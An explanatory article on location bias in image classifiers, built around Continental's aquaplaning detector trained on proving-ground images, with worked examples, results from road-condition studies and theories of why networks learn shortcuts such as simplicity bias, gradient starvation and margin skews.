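# When the Location in an Image Predicts the Label in Training but Not in Use

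## What does it mean for a location to be tied to the label only in training?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes. Its developers collect example pictures, label each one with the correct class, and use a learning algorithm to search for a rule that reproduces those labels. If the pictures of one class come from one place and most other pictures come from elsewhere, a rule that recognises the place will also reproduce most of the labels. If the program learns that rule, the developers may not notice until it is used on other roads or in other buildings. Researchers count this link between place and class as a form of dataset bias, meaning a regularity found in a collection of images but not in the world outside it.

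One example is a camera system that warns drivers of aquaplaning, or hydroplaning, in which a film of water separates the tyre from the road. *Hydroplaning Avoidance*, by Hartmann, Klöster and colleagues, describes such a system from the car-parts manufacturer Continental. A rolling tyre has to push water out from under itself. Once the pressure in the wedge of water in front of the tyre exceeds the air pressure inside it, the tyre floats up and the driver can generally no longer steer. Before that point, the displaced water leaves as splash and spray, which small cameras in the exterior mirrors can capture.

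Dry and merely wet roads are easy to photograph, but aquaplaning is not, because driving into it in traffic is extremely dangerous. Continental photographs it at its proving ground, the Contidrom, where engineers fill basins with water to a chosen depth. Hartmann and colleagues had no aquaplaning images from public roads when they wrote their paper.

### Basic terms

The label is the answer a classifier must give for an image, here "aquaplaning" or "safe". (Continental's system distinguishes dry, wet and aquaplaning risk, but two classes are enough to explain the problem.) The algorithm learns from a training set of labelled images, and developers check the result on a second collection, the test set. Deployment is the use of the trained classifier, here in ordinary traffic. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers commonly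 create both sets by splitting one pool of images at random, so that both follow the same distribution. A random split also carries every regularity of the pool into both sets. If all aquaplaning images in the pool show the Contidrom, so do those in the test set, and a high test score is no evidence of how well the classifier works on public roads.

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent if this is true once a third variable is known. For example, open umbrellas and slow traffic occur together in a city because rain causes both. Once we know whether it is raining, the number of umbrellas may give no further information about the traffic. In that case, umbrellas and traffic are dependent, but conditionally independent given the rain.

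Whether two variables are independent depends on the population. Location and label can be dependent in a folder of training images but independent on a country's roads, and location bias is a problem because of that difference.

### The bias model

*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) represents the situation as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Its four variables are the label L, the input image I, the signal S and the bias variable B. S is what determines the label in the scene, which in the aquaplaning case is the standing water. B is a property that affects the image, and it depends on the label in training but not in use. Here B is the location.

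One arrow runs from S to L because the water determines whether "aquaplaning" is the correct label. No arrow runs from B to L, so moving the same car and water to a different road would not change the correct label.

Two more arrows run into the image, one from S and one from B, because a photograph of the water also shows the place. Reimers and colleagues write only that the location determines the background, but in his dissertation, *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), Reimers names the tarmac and the road markings. A classifier can learn about a location only through such background features, because it receives the pixels but not the location itself. The model also assumes that S can be recovered from I, meaning that the picture contains enough information for a good classifier to detect the water without relying on the place.

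The remaining arrow, from S to B, exists only in the training set. There, the way people collected the images makes the location depend on the water, and therefore on the label. In deployment there is no such arrow, so B is independent of both S and L. A test set in which this also holds is called unbiased. If ⊥ means "is independent of", then B ⊥ L holds in deployment but not in training, while L ⊥ B | S holds in both. That is, once you know how much water there is, the location gives no further information about the label.

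For Reimers and colleagues, the S-to-B arrow describes how the dataset is assembled. Physically, the dependence runs the other way, because the proving ground supplies the water. Their illustration is a collection of cat and dog pictures in which fur colour is the bias variable. People include a picture because it shows a cat or a dog, and they accept a skewed mix of fur colours if necessary. Nobody would correct the fur colours if that meant a badly wrong ratio of cats to dogs. Continental's engineers made their decisions in the same order. They needed aquaplaning and went to the Contidrom to get it.

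Reimers adds that the direction of the arrow reflects an expectation about what stays the same. He expects researchers to make sure that the distribution of S in the training set matches the real world, and to pay less attention to B. He supports this argument about how careful people behave with examples, not measurements. The argument is convincing about how location came to depend on the label, but less so about the water. A basin filled to a set depth may not resemble rain on a rutted motorway, and a useful training set contains far more aquaplaning than a driver will ever meet. A real detector would therefore face some change in S as well as the change in B that the model describes.

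Such a dataset can result from carelessness, but Reimers lists several reasons why competent people knowingly create one. In the aquaplaning case, collecting the missing data would be dangerous. In other cases, it would be unethical. For example, images of severe illness may show traces of the treatment, and doctors could avoid these traces only by withholding treatment from patients who need it. Sometimes the combination of class and background is too rare to find.

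### Label against location, in numbers

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 300 of which show aquaplaning. The engineers also took some safe images at the proving ground.

| Training set | Proving ground | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning | 300 | 0 |
| Safe | 100 | 600 |

Each combination of label and location is a cell, and the cell "aquaplaning on a public road" is empty. Aquaplaning appears in 30% of all the images, but in 75% of the proving-ground images and none of the public-road images, so the location strongly predicts the label. The rule "label an image as aquaplaning if it shows the proving ground" doesn't use the water at all, yet it gives the correct label for 900 of the 1,000 images. A rule like this, which works on the training distribution by using something other than the signal, is called a shortcut.

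The columns must be read differently for deployment, because customers do not drive on the Contidrom. But a classifier reacts to how a place looks, and some public roads will have similar tarmac or also lack markings.

| Deployment | Road that looks like the proving ground | Other public road |
|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning | 30 | 270 |
| Safe | 70 | 630 |

The share of aquaplaning is now 30% in both columns, so the look of the road gives no information about the label. The shortcut gets 660 images right, fewer than the 700 a program would get by always answering "safe", and it misses 270 of the 300 dangerous cases. The overall share stays at 30% in this example so that only the link between location and label changes. On real roads the share would be far smaller.

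### Why an unfamiliar place is a different problem

A classifier can also fail in a new place because the place looks unfamiliar. If engineers could safely photograph both classes on the same German roads, and did so in the same proportions on every road, location would not predict the label in training, and the classifier would have no location shortcut to learn. It might still make mistakes if the camera were then sold in a country with reddish asphalt, because the pictures would be unlike anything in its training set.

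Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give this distinction a mathematical form. Their causal graph is almost the same as the one above: some features determine the label, others do not, and the image depends on both. Take a feature of the irrelevant kind, such as the look of the road, and let p(z) be the frequency of a value z in training and q(z) its frequency in use. Values that occur in only one of the two environments produce what Ye and colleagues call diversity shift. Values that occur in both, but with different label probabilities, produce correlation shift. For a feature with separate values, their two measures are:

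- D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over the values that occur in only one environment
- D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over the values that occur in both, with y running over the labels

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to a value that rarely appears in one of the environments.

In the reddish-asphalt example, the two environments have no road appearance in common, so D_div is 1 and D_cor is 0. In the two tables above, D_div is 0 and D_cor is about 0.31. If we read the aquaplaning case more strictly and assume that nothing on a public road ever resembles the proving ground, D_div is 0.20 and D_cor is still about 0.23. Location remains tied to the label because the training set also linked public roads to safety. A classifier trained without images of aquaplaning on public roads can make errors there even if no later image resembles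 the Contidrom.

Ye and colleagues found that one kind of shift dominates in most existing datasets, and that most of the training algorithms they compared beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds. A developer who mistakes a location tied to the label for one that is merely unfamiliar may therefore choose a method that does not help. Looking at the images does not always show which kind of shift is present. People can see almost no difference between ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its later replica ImageNet-V2, yet Ye and colleagues measured a non-trivial correlation shift between them. Their procedure needs labelled images from both environments, but engineers working on aquaplaning lack such images from public roads, so they have to reason from how they collected their data.

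*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that correlates with both the labels and some features of the input. The location of a photograph fits this description well.

### When the location matters in use as well

The argument so far assumes that location and label are independent in deployment. Reimers and colleagues claim that their model fits many situations in computer vision, but not all, and they give a counterexample: a system that predicts absence from work and should ignore pregnancy. The bias variable is the employee's sex, and the signal is the chance of being absent. Sex influences that chance both in the training data and when an employer uses the system. Because the dependence exists outside the data, collecting the data more carefully would not remove it. Fairness may be a good reason to make the system ignore sex, but there is no reason to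 expect it to predict absences better as a result.

Roads raise a milder version of the same doubt, since some flood more often than others. *Aquaplaning*, a guide for motorists, says rainwater tends to collect on bridges, on curves and in depressions. A motorists' guide is weak evidence for a claim about road engineering, but the industry acts on the same idea. Hartmann and colleagues note that present measures against aquaplaning consist almost entirely of drainage and speed limits, which authorities apply to particular stretches of road. Continental plans to warn approaching cars of a "potential aquaplaning spot" using a digital map, which would be useless if location and danger were independent.

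This adds an arrow from B to S to the graph in deployment. The location changes how likely standing water is, and the water still determines the label. Knowing the location therefore helps only when the image doesn't show the water perfectly. Suppose a blurred night image is five times as likely to arise under aquaplaning as under safe conditions. On a stretch where 1% of all images show aquaplaning, the probability that this one does is about 5%. In a dip where 10% of all images do, it is about 36%, so a classifier would be right to take the dip into account.

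Whether the location and the label are independent in deployment also depends on what counts as deployment. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, and it could make reasonably good predictions by combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. The hospital would have remained informative for images from those same hospitals as long as their rates held, but the classifier performed surprisingly poorly on images from new hospitals.

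Even the appearance of the tarmac is partly signal, not just background, because the formula that Hartmann and colleagues use for the speed at which a tyre starts to float includes the roughness of the road surface as well as the depth of the water. Road markings are more likely to have no bearing on aquaplaning in use, though a developer would have to check whether badly drained roads also tend to have worn paint.

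Public roads may well have their own pattern, with standing water more common in underpasses and dips, but a classifier trained on images from the Contidrom proving ground has learned what the Contidrom looks like. That doesn't help it at a flooded underpass with ordinary tarmac and lane markings, because the only similar images in its training set are safe ones.

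## What happened when an aquaplaning detector was trained at a proving ground?

Hartmann and colleagues reported their first results with the Contidrom images in 2019. When they trained and tested their three-class classifier only on images from the proving ground, it recognised 97.4% of the aquaplaning images. When they added dry and wet images from public roads, that figure fell to 89.2%. They concluded from the drop that the classifier had probably learned, in part, to recognise the Contidrom. It may have, but the drop also has simpler explanations, and none of the tests included aquaplaning on a public road.

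### From picture to class

A wide-angle camera in a mirror captures much more than the wheel, so the program crops the image to a region near the tyre, where the spray appears. Hartmann and colleagues call this choice of region crucial. It has to show enough to separate the classes but as little of the surroundings as possible, because a classifier trained on limited data could otherwise learn from things unrelated to the state of the road. They therefore knew about this danger before they ran the experiments. A crop can remove trees and crash barriers, but one that shows the spray will usually show some tarmac too.

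The program then divides the region into a grid of equal squares and describes each one by its gradients, the directions in which the brightness changes. A common description, the histogram of oriented gradients, counts how often each direction occurs. The edge of a lane marking produces one dominant direction, while a cloud of droplets produces many weak ones. Principal component analysis can shorten these descriptions by keeping only the combinations of numbers that vary most.

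Fisher vector encoding turns the descriptions of all the squares into a single list of numbers for the image. During training, the program fits a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the local patterns in the training images as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. For an image with descriptions x₁, …, x_T, it then computes

∇_θ log p(x₁, …, x_T | θ)

where θ stands for the parameters of the clusters, such as their centres and widths. This gradient expresses how the clusters would have to shift to fit the image better. Spray shifts them in one direction and dry tarmac in another, but the list has no separate entries for water and for road surface.

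Finally, a linear support vector machine multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training images on either side. Hartmann and colleagues mention deep neural networks only as a promising extension, but much simpler classifiers like this one can also pick up on a location.

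### With and without public roads

In the experiment "only Contidrom", the images for all three classes came from the proving ground. "All data" added dry and wet images from public roads, but no aquaplaning images. In both experiments, Hartmann and colleagues trained on half of the images and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Experiment | Dry | Wet | Aquaplaning | All images | Mean of the three classes |
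|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Contidrom | 93.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| All data | 99.0% | 100% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 96.0% |

Both summary figures improved, but the share of aquaplaning images that the classifier missed rose from 2.6% to 10.8%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have preferred the second classifier.

All of these rates may be optimistic, because Hartmann and colleagues do not describe how they divided the images into training and testing halves. Successive pictures from one drive look almost the same, so if some went into training and their neighbours into testing, the test was easier than it appears.

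In a further test, they trained the classifier only on Contidrom images and tested it on a mixture of Contidrom and public-road images. They report that performance decreased for dry and wet roads, but not by how much, and conclude that the classifier had overfitted to the training environment. That conclusion is fair, but it is about unfamiliar places. The site as a whole could not predict the label in training, because every training image came from the Contidrom.

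### Did the classifier learn the site?

A location shortcut need not lower the detection rate for aquaplaning images from the Contidrom, yet the argument for a shortcut rests on the fall from 97.4% to 89.2%. In the Contidrom-only experiment, every image shows the site, so the site gives no information about the class. Once the training set includes public roads, the site becomes evidence for aquaplaning, because aquaplaning appears nowhere else. All the aquaplaning images in the test also show the Contidrom, so a classifier that uses this cue would be more likely to label them correctly. We would expect its detection rate to hold steady or rise, and its mistakes to be false alarms on dry and wet images from the proving ground.

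Instead, the detection rate fell, and the classifier got 100% of the wet images right, to the nearest percentage point. Some of those wet images came from the Contidrom, so the classifier can't simply have been labelling every image from there as aquaplaning.

A narrower version of the paper's explanation is still possible. The aquaplaning images come from water basins, and the dry and wet images may come from other parts of the site. If so, a basin's surface or edge could have predicted aquaplaning even in the Contidrom-only experiment. Some public roads might resemble the basin, which would make the cue less useful and lower the detection rate. But then the Contidrom-only classifier would have been the one that relied more on location.

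Class proportions offer another explanation. Hartmann and colleagues do not give the number of images per class, but the proportions can be estimated from their results because the overall rate is the average of the class rates weighted by class size. If the classifier gets 99.5% of the dry and wet images in "all data" right, and h is the share of aquaplaning images, then 98.5 = 99.5(1 − h) + 89.2h, so h ≈ 10%. Across every possible mix of dry and wet images, aquaplaning made up roughly 5% to 14% of "all data", compared with 40% to 56% of "only Contidrom".

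A change of that size can lower the detection rate without any help from the location. Imagine a classifier that measures only the amount of spray. Its scores follow a normal distribution for safe images and another, with the same spread, for aquaplaning. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, the threshold with the fewest errors lies at

t = d/2 + (1/d) · ln((1 − h)/h)

standard deviations above the safe average. When h is 50%, a detection rate of 97.4% requires d to be about 3.9. If we now reduce h to 10% and leave the scores unchanged, the threshold moves up, because safe images have become so much more common. The detection rate falls to about 92%, and at 5% it falls to about 88%. In both cases, the classifier gets more than 99% of the safe images right. The real results look much like this, although the calculation contains no location at all.

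A support vector machine doesn't set its threshold in exactly this way, and developers can compensate for a rare class by giving it more weight. Hartmann and colleagues don't mention doing this.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public-road images were also more varied. Some wet roads probably produced spray that looked more like aquaplaning than anything in the wet images from the Contidrom. Classifying those images correctly would have required a stricter criterion for "aquaplaning". The encoding may have made this harder, because the clusters had to describe many new road surfaces as well as spray, possibly leaving less detail for the spray.

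To tell these explanations apart, the engineers could have kept the class proportions the same in both experiments and reported errors separately for Contidrom and public-road images. Even then, they would not have known how the classifier responds to aquaplaning on a public road.

### The missing case

Good results on the available images are weak evidence that the classifier would do well on the missing ones. Suppose, for example, that it adds a score for spray to a score for the place and warns the driver if the total is above 3.

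| Image | Spray | Place | Total | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning, Contidrom | 3 | +1 | 4 | Yes |
| Wet, Contidrom | 1 | +1 | 2 | No |
| Wet, public road | 1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Aquaplaning, public road | 3 | −1 | 2 | No |

The first three answers are correct, and Continental had access only to those three cases. A better classifier, which ignored the place and warned whenever the spray score was above 2, would also get them right. The two differ only in the last row, where the first classifier fails to warn the driver.

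The main risk on public roads is therefore a missed warning. Ordinary tarmac and lane markings appeared only in safe training images, so a classifier that relies on location needs stronger evidence of water before it gives a warning on a road that has them. The same shortcut would cause a false alarm only if a safe public road looked like the proving ground, which is probably less common.

Continental wants the system to tell the driver a safe speed before the tyres lose contact with the road, and to alert vehicles further back. If the camera misses the danger, it cannot trigger either message. Continental considers the system especially important for automated vehicles, which have to avoid aquaplaning without a human driver's experience.

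Continental plans to supplement the camera with an accelerometer inside the tyre, which can also register the water. Hartmann and colleagues drove a car through a basin at 60 km/h, below the speed of about 75 km/h at which it would have floated completely. The sensor picked up oscillations of roughly 500 to 1,100 Hz at the front edge of the tyre's contact area, but not at the back. Its signal doesn't depend on how the tarmac or lane markings look, so it might catch cases that the camera misses because of the background. The researchers present this as a demonstration and give no detection rate.

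### A test track without the same shortcut

A model trained on images from a test track can perform poorly elsewhere even if the location does not predict the label. For the 2022 dataset *RoadSaW*, Cordes, Reinders and colleagues used sprinklers to wet asphalt, cobblestone and concrete on a test track, then drove a truck over them with a camera behind the windscreen and a sensor that measured the film of water. They recorded every surface at every level of wetness, so recognising a stretch of track should reveal little about how wet it is. The water was far shallower than in an aquaplaning test. Asphalt counted as very wet from 0.05 mm, while the Contidrom basin held about 10 to 20 mm.

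Cordes and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish six classes, a dry and a wet class for each of three surfaces. They put all images from each drive into either the training data or the test data. On the ordinary test set, the network achieved an F1 score of 95.8%. This score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of the network's predictions of a class that are correct. They then tested the network on three further sets.

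| Test images | Season | Vehicle | Rain or wipers on the windscreen | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | November | Truck | No | 95.8% |
| Changed season | May | Truck | No | 88.3% |
| Changed vehicle and windscreen | November | Car | Yes | 28.9% |
| All three changed | June | Car | Yes | 51.2% |

The camera sat 2.66 m above the road in the truck but 1.26 m in the car, and the wipers sometimes covered most of the road. These changes reduced the network's performance far more than the new season did. Oddly, the network did better when all three conditions changed than when the season stayed the same. Each of these sets contains only eight clips of 13 to 33 seconds, so a few badly obscured clips could have a large effect on the results.

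In training, none of these conditions indicated whether a road was wet or dry. The network failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. It was not tested at a new location. Its average confidence on the worst set was still 0.58, about twice its F1 score there, so a developer could not have judged from confidence alone how badly it was doing.

A later dataset from two members of the same team has a problem closer to the one at the Contidrom. For *Camera-Based Road Snow Coverage Estimation*, Cordes and Broszio (2023) collected images of fresh, packed and partial snow in Finland, on a test track and nearby public roads. They could record fresh snow on only one day, at the track, so the dataset has no images of fresh snow on public roads. It also has no images of the other two classes from that day. A network could therefore recognise fresh snow by the light on one February day. They kept each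 clip entirely in training or in testing, but this does not help if all the fresh-snow clips share the same light. Their network reached an F1 score of 97.2% on the three classes. Snow is easy to see, so the score may well be deserved, but they did not test whether the network used the day or the place.

### Recent tests at new locations

According to *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), methods for assessing wet roads are tied to particular infrastructure and often need new labels or further training in a new region. A few recent studies have measured this problem, but none of them concerns aquaplaning.

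Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Detection of Road Surface Conditions*, used about 21,500 images from 45 roadside cameras in New York State. Their classifier distinguishes severe snow, snow, wet, dry and poor visibility. They split the images in two ways. In one split, every camera supplied both training and validation images, while in the other, the validation images came from cameras not used in training.

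| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 80.8% | 69.1% |
| Image and weather forecast | 86.8% | 80.7% |

With images alone, the classifier's accuracy was 11.7 percentage points lower on new cameras than on familiar ones. Unfamiliar backgrounds may partly explain the gap. But cameras also differ in how often they record snow, so the classifier may recognise a familiar camera and predict its usual condition, much as the pneumonia classifier did with hospitals. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Adding forecasts of temperature, snowfall and other weather, which contain no picture of the road, reduced the gap to 6.1 points. Combining several models brought the final accuracy on new cameras to 81.5%.

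Sutter and colleagues also removed half of the cameras from the training data. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on new cameras but by only 0.1 on familiar ones. Having fewer images therefore mattered little in itself, and the loss on new cameras came mainly from training on fewer places.

New locations do not always cause such a large drop. Sutter and colleagues cite an earlier study by Khan and Ahmed, whose classifier for Wyoming roads scored about 95% on 300 images from new sites. That classifier had only three road classes, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that better images and the smaller test may also explain the difference.

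Variety in the training images also seems to matter for recognising the type of road surface. *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024) compares training on crowdsourced street images with training on images that one vehicle took in a Brazilian town. With equal numbers of training images, a model trained on the crowdsourced images reached an F1 score of 0.81 on the Brazilian ones, while a model trained on the Brazilian images reached only 0.56 on the crowdsourced ones. Some of the gap may exist because one test set was harder than the other.

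*Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (2025) kept training and test samples at least 55 metres apart and added three separate test drives. The gap prevents almost identical pictures from appearing in both sets, but the test images may still show a road used in training. The New York test is stricter because it used cameras unseen in training.

The largest drop appears in *FRED*, a study of flooded roads around Brisbane. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) trained a network to outline water hazards in images from one location, Mount Cotton, and tested it on four others. They measured intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and correct outlines overlap divided by the total area that either covers. The network scored 86.9% at Mount Cotton, but 31.1%, 18.8%, 18.0% and 6.9% at the other locations.

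The comparison exaggerates the effect of location. The network scored 86.9% on the same images it was trained on, so it might have scored lower even on new images from Mount Cotton. The type of water also differed. Mount Cotton had puddles, three of the other locations had major flooding, and one had a running stream. Another model, trained by other researchers on videos of urban floods, scored 43.4% at the location where the Mount Cotton network scored 6.9%, so the images there were not impossible to analyse. However, that model scored only about 19% to 30% at the other four locations.

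Malone and colleagues also found frequent false alarms where shadows or uneven surfaces changed the look of the road. These could make an automated car brake suddenly for no reason, so a developer can't fix missed warnings simply by making the system more sensitive.

Unlike Continental, Malone and colleagues have images of deep water on public roads, and for four of their five locations they also recorded the same road when it was dry. A model could learn from these pairs what water looks like against an unchanged background. But the driver approached the water only as closely as was safe, so the images show flooded roads ahead of the car, not the spray from a tyre that is about to lose contact with the road at speed.

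## Why does a classifier learn the place instead of the water?

The Contidrom experiments do not settle whether that particular classifier used the location, but there are good reasons to expect that many classifiers would. If the water is hard to see, the location may predict the training labels better than the water does. A classifier doesn't need the location when the water is easy to see, but neural networks often use such unnecessary cues anyway, and researchers disagree about why.

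### When the location is the better clue

Suppose a training set contains 500 aquaplaning images and 500 safe ones. A water cue, such as heavy spray, predicts the label correctly for 90% of the images in each class. The location does so for 98%, because 490 of the aquaplaning images come from the proving ground and 490 of the safe ones come from public roads. Suppose also that the two cues are conditionally independent given the label, so the water cue is equally reliable in both places.

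Heavy spray is then 9 times as common among aquaplaning images as among safe ones (90% against 10%). A public road is 49 times as common among safe images as among aquaplaning images (98% against 2%). If an image shows heavy spray on a public road, the odds of aquaplaning are therefore 9 to 49, and

P(aquaplaning | spray, public road) = 9 / (9 + 49) ≈ 16%.

Counting the images gives the same answer. Of the 10 aquaplaning images from public roads, 9 show heavy spray, but so do 49 of the 490 safe ones.

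When the location and the water suggest different labels, the location is the better guide in this training set, so the most accurate rule is to use only the location. That rule is right 98% of the time in training but misses every case of aquaplaning on public roads. A rule that used only the water would be right 90% of the time in training and on public roads, but a developer who compared the two rules on the biased images would reject it.

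| Location matches label in training | Training accuracy of the best rule | Aquaplaning detected on public roads | Computed probability, given spray on a public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 0% | 16% |
| 85% | 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 50% (no link) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At 85%, the odds for the location fall to about 5.7, and the water outweighs the location. The classifier makes the same decisions as one that ignores the location, but its confidence in a correct warning on a public road is 61% instead of 90%. If the system alerts the driver only above 80% confidence, it still gives no warning.

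In the Contidrom case, no training images showed aquaplaning on a public road. If even a few safe public-road images show the same spray as the aquaplaning images, the probability of aquaplaning estimated from the training data is zero for public-road images with that spray. A better learning algorithm would only match this estimate more closely.

### When the water alone would be enough

If a classifier can detect the water without error, as is possible in the model by Reimers and colleagues, knowing the location doesn't make it more accurate. The most accurate rule in training is then also the most accurate rule on public roads.

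But a rule that also adds points for the place may fit the training images just as well, as in the earlier example of the missed warning. Which rule the developer gets depends on the learning algorithm.

A neural network computes its answer using many adjustable weights. Developers usually train it by gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's errors with a formula called the loss, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. Most explanations of shortcuts concern what happens during these steps or the weights that training ends with.

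### Simple cues come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of this training to produce simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the images as well as a given cue allows. One piece is enough if one class always has low values of the cue and the other always has high values, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands.

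In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class combined zeros with cars, and the other combined ones with trucks. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 of these images reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs at random between test images had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, but when the digits were swapped instead, the networks did no better than chance. Yet one of these networks, when trained on the photographs alone, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so it could learn the photographs but didn't when the digits were there.

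In that experiment, the digits were a perfect cue, so a classifier could ignore the photographs without losing accuracy. In another experiment, with artificial data, a classifier could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple cue but 100% using any one of the complex cues. Small networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 94% to 95% on new data. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

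Simplicity bias would explain location shortcuts if the place looks simpler than the water, but Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that misleading cues in general are simpler. A lane marking has a straight edge and spray has no fixed shape, yet a rule based on the amount of spray could also be a one-piece rule. No one has measured whether tarmac is simpler than spray in this sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier experiments used partly artificial images because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

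### A cue that removes the need for others

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns the location first, but not why it fails to learn the water afterwards. One possible reason lies in the usual loss, called cross-entropy. If m is the network's score in favour of the correct label, the loss for an image is

ln(1 + e^(−m)),

and the image's influence on the next change of the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). At the start, m is about 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once the location alone has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The water is still visible in the image, but the image now has little influence on the weights.

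In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) described how a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one in the same class, which they called gradient starvation. The Contidrom is visible in every aquaplaning image taken there, but darkness or drops on the lens may hide the spray in some.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j:

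dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

where s_i is the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* is the final response to feature j. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and the network's learning of one affects the other. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, a common simplification for very wide networks.

One experiment used points on a plane that formed two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of 0.1, the network used almost only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimisation method and several common ways of limiting the weights did not restore the curved boundary.

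Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits is closer to the location problem, but it is weaker evidence for starvation. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in another, but for only 10% in the test. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. However, a quarter of the images were deliberately mislabelled, so shape could predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time. Even where colour matched the label only 80% of the time, its odds of being right were 4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for shape. The opening calculation therefore predicts the failure without starvation.

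### Why the rare images matter

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for shortcuts in tasks where these explanations do not apply. In these tasks, the true signal always gives the right answer and is as simple as the misleading cue, which is sometimes wrong. They found two reasons why a linear classifier may still use the cue.

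One reason is called a geometric skew. It concerns the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The support vector machine that Continental used is, in its strict form, a maximum-margin classifier.

A small example shows how a classifier can learn the place instead of the water. Each image has a water value between −1 and 1, positive for aquaplaning, and a place value of +1 for the proving ground or −1 for a public road. Aquaplaning images from the proving ground and safe images from public roads are plentiful, so both groups include borderline cases. The few safe images from the proving ground are all clear-cut, and there are no images of aquaplaning on public roads.

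| Closest image in each group | Water | Place | Score: 5 × water | Score: 2 × water + 0.6 × place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning, proving ground | 0.2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe, public road | −0.2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Safe, proving ground | −0.8 | +1 | −4 | −1 |
| Faint aquaplaning, public road (not in training) | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

Both rules classify every training image correctly with a margin of at least 1. The squared weights add up to 25 for the water-only rule but only 4.36 for the rule that includes the place. The water-only rule needs a large weight because of the borderline images, and the place value helps classify those images. The support vector machine therefore learns the second rule, which misses aquaplaning on a public road whenever the water value is below 0.3.

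The effect depends on the rare groups having fewer hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needed larger weights to separate all its training images as they added more, both with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They suspect this is because larger sets contain more unusual images, but do not prove it.

Let r be the weight length needed to classify only the rare, contradictory images from the signal, divided by the length needed to classify all images from the signal. If the misleading cue takes the values ±1, they prove that its weight lies between

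1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

When r = 0.04, the weight on place is at least 0.6. Moving an image to the other kind of place then changes its score by at least 1.2, which is enough to reverse the classifier's answer for an image with a margin of 1. As r approaches 1, the weight on place must approach 0.

Researchers drew a line on each CIFAR-10 photograph, in a colour that predicted the class only in training. A standard image network's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points or more when the colour no longer predicted the class. The researchers attribute the loss to a geometric skew, although their theorem covers only linear classifiers.

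The other reason is a statistical skew, which can arise even if the maximum-margin classifier would ignore the place. Suppose there are no borderline images, so every water value is exactly +1 or −1, and all four combinations of label and place appear in training. If the place matches the label in a share p of each class, the first step of gradient descent changes the place weight 2p − 1 times as much as the water weight. At p = 0.98, the place weight changes 96% as much.

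Later steps correct this very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse the loss e^(−m), which behaves much like cross-entropy. For this small example, with both weights starting at zero, the equations have an exact solution after training time t:

- water weight = ½ ln(1 + 2pt) + ½ ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)
- place weight = ½ ln(1 + 2pt) − ½ ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

| Training time | Water weight | Place weight | Score for faint aquaplaning (water 0.2) on a public road |
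|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 1.9 | +0.6 |

The place weight never decreases. It approaches ½ ln 49, half the logarithm of the odds in the first example, while the water weight slowly grows past it. If a developer stops training at 10,000 steps, the classifier labels every training image correctly but misses faint aquaplaning on public roads.

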